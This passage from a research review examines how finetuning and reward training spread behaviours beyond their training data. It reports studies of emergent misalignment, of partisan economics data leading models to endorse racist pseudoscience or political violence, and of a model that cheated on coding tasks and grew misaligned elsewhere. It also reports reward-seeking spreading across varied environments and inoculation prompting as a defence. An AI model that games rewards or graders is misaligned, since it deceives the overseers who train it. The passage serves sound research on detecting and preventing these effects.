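Finetuning on the enlarged dataset often did as well as prompting, and sometimes better. The added statements all followed from the original data, so they gave the model no new facts but made the existing ones easier for it to use, as with the reworded and reordered biographies. The method takes extra computation, and it can add only the inferences that the model draws correctly when the facts are in its prompt. All the main experiments used one model and multiple-choice scoring, though other studies have found the reversal curse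 in several models.

### Opinions that spread beyond their topic

Finetuning can spread a disposition much more widely than it spreads a fact. Betley and colleagues produced broad misalignment by finetuning on insecure code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) cites later studies that found the same effect after training on bad medical advice and on examples of cheating to earn rewards, in models that reason before answering, and in reward training.

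Several of these studies explain the spread of misalignment to other tasks through personas, or characters that a model can take on. They found features inside the network that correspond to a persona and help cause the misalignment. Soligo and colleagues showed that a broad change of persona is an easier solution for the model than a narrow change in behaviour, much as models learn an easily extracted feature more readily than another that fits the same data. Minegishi and colleagues instead attribute the spread to networks storing many features in overlapping directions, so that strengthening one can strengthen others.

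Insecure code is harmful in itself. Graham and colleagues tested whether respectable data could have similar effects by finetuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, academic answers. One set of answers leaned right, favouring free markets and low public spending, and another leaned left. The answers mentioned no parties or politicians, were factually defensible and passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

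They then asked about other topics, such as criminal justice, the environment and holidays. A judge model placed each answer on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and the shift was the finetuned model's average score minus the original model's. They repeated this with data closer to what a business might use:

| Training data | Examples | Average shift on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
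| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | +0.152 |

The models' answers to politically neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly changed. Their mathematics scores stayed within one percentage point of the original, so a routine check for lost abilities would have shown no problem. In some answers, however, models trained on right-leaning economics endorsed racist pseudoscience about intelligence, and a left-leaning model defended political violence. Graham and colleagues report, in slides for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, that one model gave extreme answers to harmless-looking prompts 28% of the time.

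The finetuning may have weakened the model's general restraint as well as shifting its politics. On prompts designed to draw out far-left views, the model trained on right-leaning economics scored 0.31 for extremity, compared with 0.11 for the original model and 0.37 for the one trained on left-leaning economics. The size of the shift also depends on the measure and the model. On an external set of opinion questions, the partisan score moved only from 0.05 to 0.01 or 0.07, and Google's Gemma 3 shifted less than GPT-4.1.

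Finetuning on a tone, like finetuning on an opinion, can change a model's answers on other topics. Graham and colleagues rewrote accurate advice about food safety in the style of a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination. After training on 100 of these answers, a model's score for challenging users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. It also scored as more credulous about religion, history and gardening. These wider shifts are harder to interpret than the political ones, because its credulity score rose by 0.27 on the neutral questions, about as much as on science.

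Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt reproduced most of the shift on economics questions, but much less of the shift on other topics. By contrast, Lampinen and colleagues found that facts generalised further from prompts than from finetuning. This may be because drawing an inference requires the model to combine several facts, which is easier when they are all in the prompt, whereas a change in disposition can affect every answer without the model having to recall anything. The amount of data may also explain some of the difference Graham and colleagues found between prompting and finetuning, because they compared five examples in a prompt with several passes through the whole training set, while Lampinen and colleagues gave both methods the same data or a large part of it.

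### Changing what the examples imply

If the spread depends on what a model infers from its training examples, trainers may be able to limit it by giving the examples a different context. Betley and colleagues did this in a control experiment where users asked for the insecure code. Inoculation prompting is a method based on the same idea, in which trainers give each training example an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

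In a simple example from Tan and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), every training answer is in Spanish and in capital letters, but the trainer wants the model to learn only the capitals. If "You always speak in Spanish" is added to the training prompts, the trained model answers in English capitals when the instruction is absent. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

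We can estimate the size of this effect from the loss. If a model would answer an English question in Spanish one time in a thousand, the choice of Spanish adds about 10 bits to the loss, and training can lower the loss a lot by making Spanish more likely everywhere. If the instruction already makes Spanish 99% likely, the choice adds only about 0.01 bits, so making Spanish even more likely would barely lower the loss. The instruction doesn't make the capitals easier to predict, so the model still learns them. If this explanation is right, the method should work only when the instruction brings out the unwanted behaviour before training begins.

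The method has also worked in reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned in other ways. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this misalignment by 75–90%, although the model still cheated almost all the time. The instruction changed what cheating implied about the model's character, but not how often training rewarded it.

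Inoculation requires trainers to name the unwanted behaviour, which is difficult when the data look harmless. Somebody preparing the economics answers might not think to write an instruction about race or political violence. Anyone who gives the trained model a similar instruction may also still be able to elicit the behaviour, much as the models that Clarke and colleagues trained showed a trait only when a cue was present.

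Another option is to add ordinary examples to the training data. When Graham and colleagues mixed the economics answers with an equal number of general assistant examples, the right-leaning model still shifted significantly on 2 of 10 topics. The left-leaning model shifted on all 10, at about half the original strength. Graham and colleagues did not test inoculation.

### Varied reward training

In reward training, a model can learn a separate trick for each environment (a task together with its scoring) or one strategy that works in many. Reward-seeking is an example of a general strategy. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, sets out when such a strategy might win. *Physics of RL* assumes that each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about the reward or relies on a local skill, and that three things then happen during training:

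- Whichever approach earns more reward becomes more common.
- The model gets better at an approach the more it uses it.
- Progress in one environment carries over in part to similar ones.

Suppose a training step in one environment has a tenth of its effect in each of the others. With 101 environments, a general habit such as reward-seeking is reinforced 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11 times as much as it would be in one environment alone, while a trick that works in only one environment gains nothing from the other 100. Reward-seeking can therefore come to dominate from a very low starting probability if the training is varied enough. In the model's simulations, plotting the number of environments required against the starting probability on log-log axes gives a nearly straight line.

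The result assumes that reasoning about the reward gives an advantage on average and that it transfers at least as well as the local skills. Either assumption could fail for a real model. Variety would also benefit other general strategies, including useful ones such as careful arithmetic.

In December 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a fuller framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) reports that van der Weij and colleagues verified it on several reward-training procedures and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. In instruction tuning, training on more kinds of task improved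 performance on new ones, but according to the framework, the same variety can also spread a strategy that the trainers don't want.

Evidence from language models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that versions of o3 became more inclined to follow the grader as reward training went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect when the same test was run on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after its reward training. The o3 result therefore cannot be assumed to hold for reward training in general. The Olmo result does not refute the framework, because the two models' training differed in many ways and the framework does not imply that every run produces a reward-seeker.

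Reward training can also spread traits that developers want. OpenAI rewarded a model in realistic scenarios for traits such as truthfulness and openness about its own reasoning, and the model improved on several broader tests of alignment. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, with 100 steps of GRPO. The model also improved on subjects left out of the training, and it was better at resisting prompts that told it to play a harmful character. The effect was much weaker on two newer models from other developers. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic training data were not good enough for those models, or that the models had less room to improve.

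### Predicting how far a behaviour will spread

A behaviour seems to carry over most widely when many different tasks reward it, or when the examples fit a familiar character better than a narrow habit. It carries over less when the prompt already accounts for it, as in inoculation. Facts learned through finetuning carry over poorly unless the training data state them in several ways or connect them to other facts. Researchers found most of these patterns by explaining existing results, which is easier than predicting new ones.

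Putting some of the training examples in a prompt takes little compute and can help predict how finetuning will change a model's answers. Graham and colleagues found that when the examples shifted the model's answers on a topic, finetuning usually shifted them further in the same direction. When the examples came from a dataset that trained a model to claim to be conscious, the prompted model expressed the associated opinions 27.4% of the time, close to the finetuned model's 31.5%. Instead telling the model to adopt the persona produced those opinions 82.3% of the time.

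Prompting a model with training examples may not reveal the most serious effects of finetuning on them. When Graham and colleagues put examples of insecure code in a prompt, the model did not become broadly misaligned, although finetuning on such code has that effect. They suggest that a prompt cannot override a model's safety training. A trainer who saw no change from the prompt could wrongly conclude that finetuning was safe. Balanced training data also does not guarantee a neutral result. GPT-4.1 moved to the political right even after training on economics answers written to be balanced, perhaps because the original model leaned left.

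For reward training, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts changes in a behaviour from how common it is beforehand and how much advantage it has under the reward. The approach borrows from population genetics, where the spread of a gene depends on its frequency and on how much it helps an organism to reproduce. For the reward itself, the equation is

dR/dt = κ × η × σ_R

where R is the average reward, σ_R is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group of answers to the same prompt, and κη is a constant. If each answer earns 1 or 0, σ_R is 0.5 when half of the answers succeed but only about 0.1 when 1% do, so progress is slow while successes are rare.

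The developers fitted the constant on a single run, then predicted the gains in 318 runs. Predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79. They used such predictions to choose filters and changes to the reward that reduced unwanted habits, such as unnecessary formatting. Predicting a result is a stricter test than explaining it afterwards, but these predictions were about gains in the rewards that training was directly increasing. Those gains are easier to forecast than a change in political opinions after training on economics.

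No comparable method yet exists for side effects on distant tasks. AISI calls most explanations of failures such as the reversal curse "post-hoc stories" rather than quantitative theories that could have predicted the failures. Testing after training can also miss side effects. Graham and colleagues chose their topics by hand, and they point out that their method cannot detect a shift on a topic they did not include.
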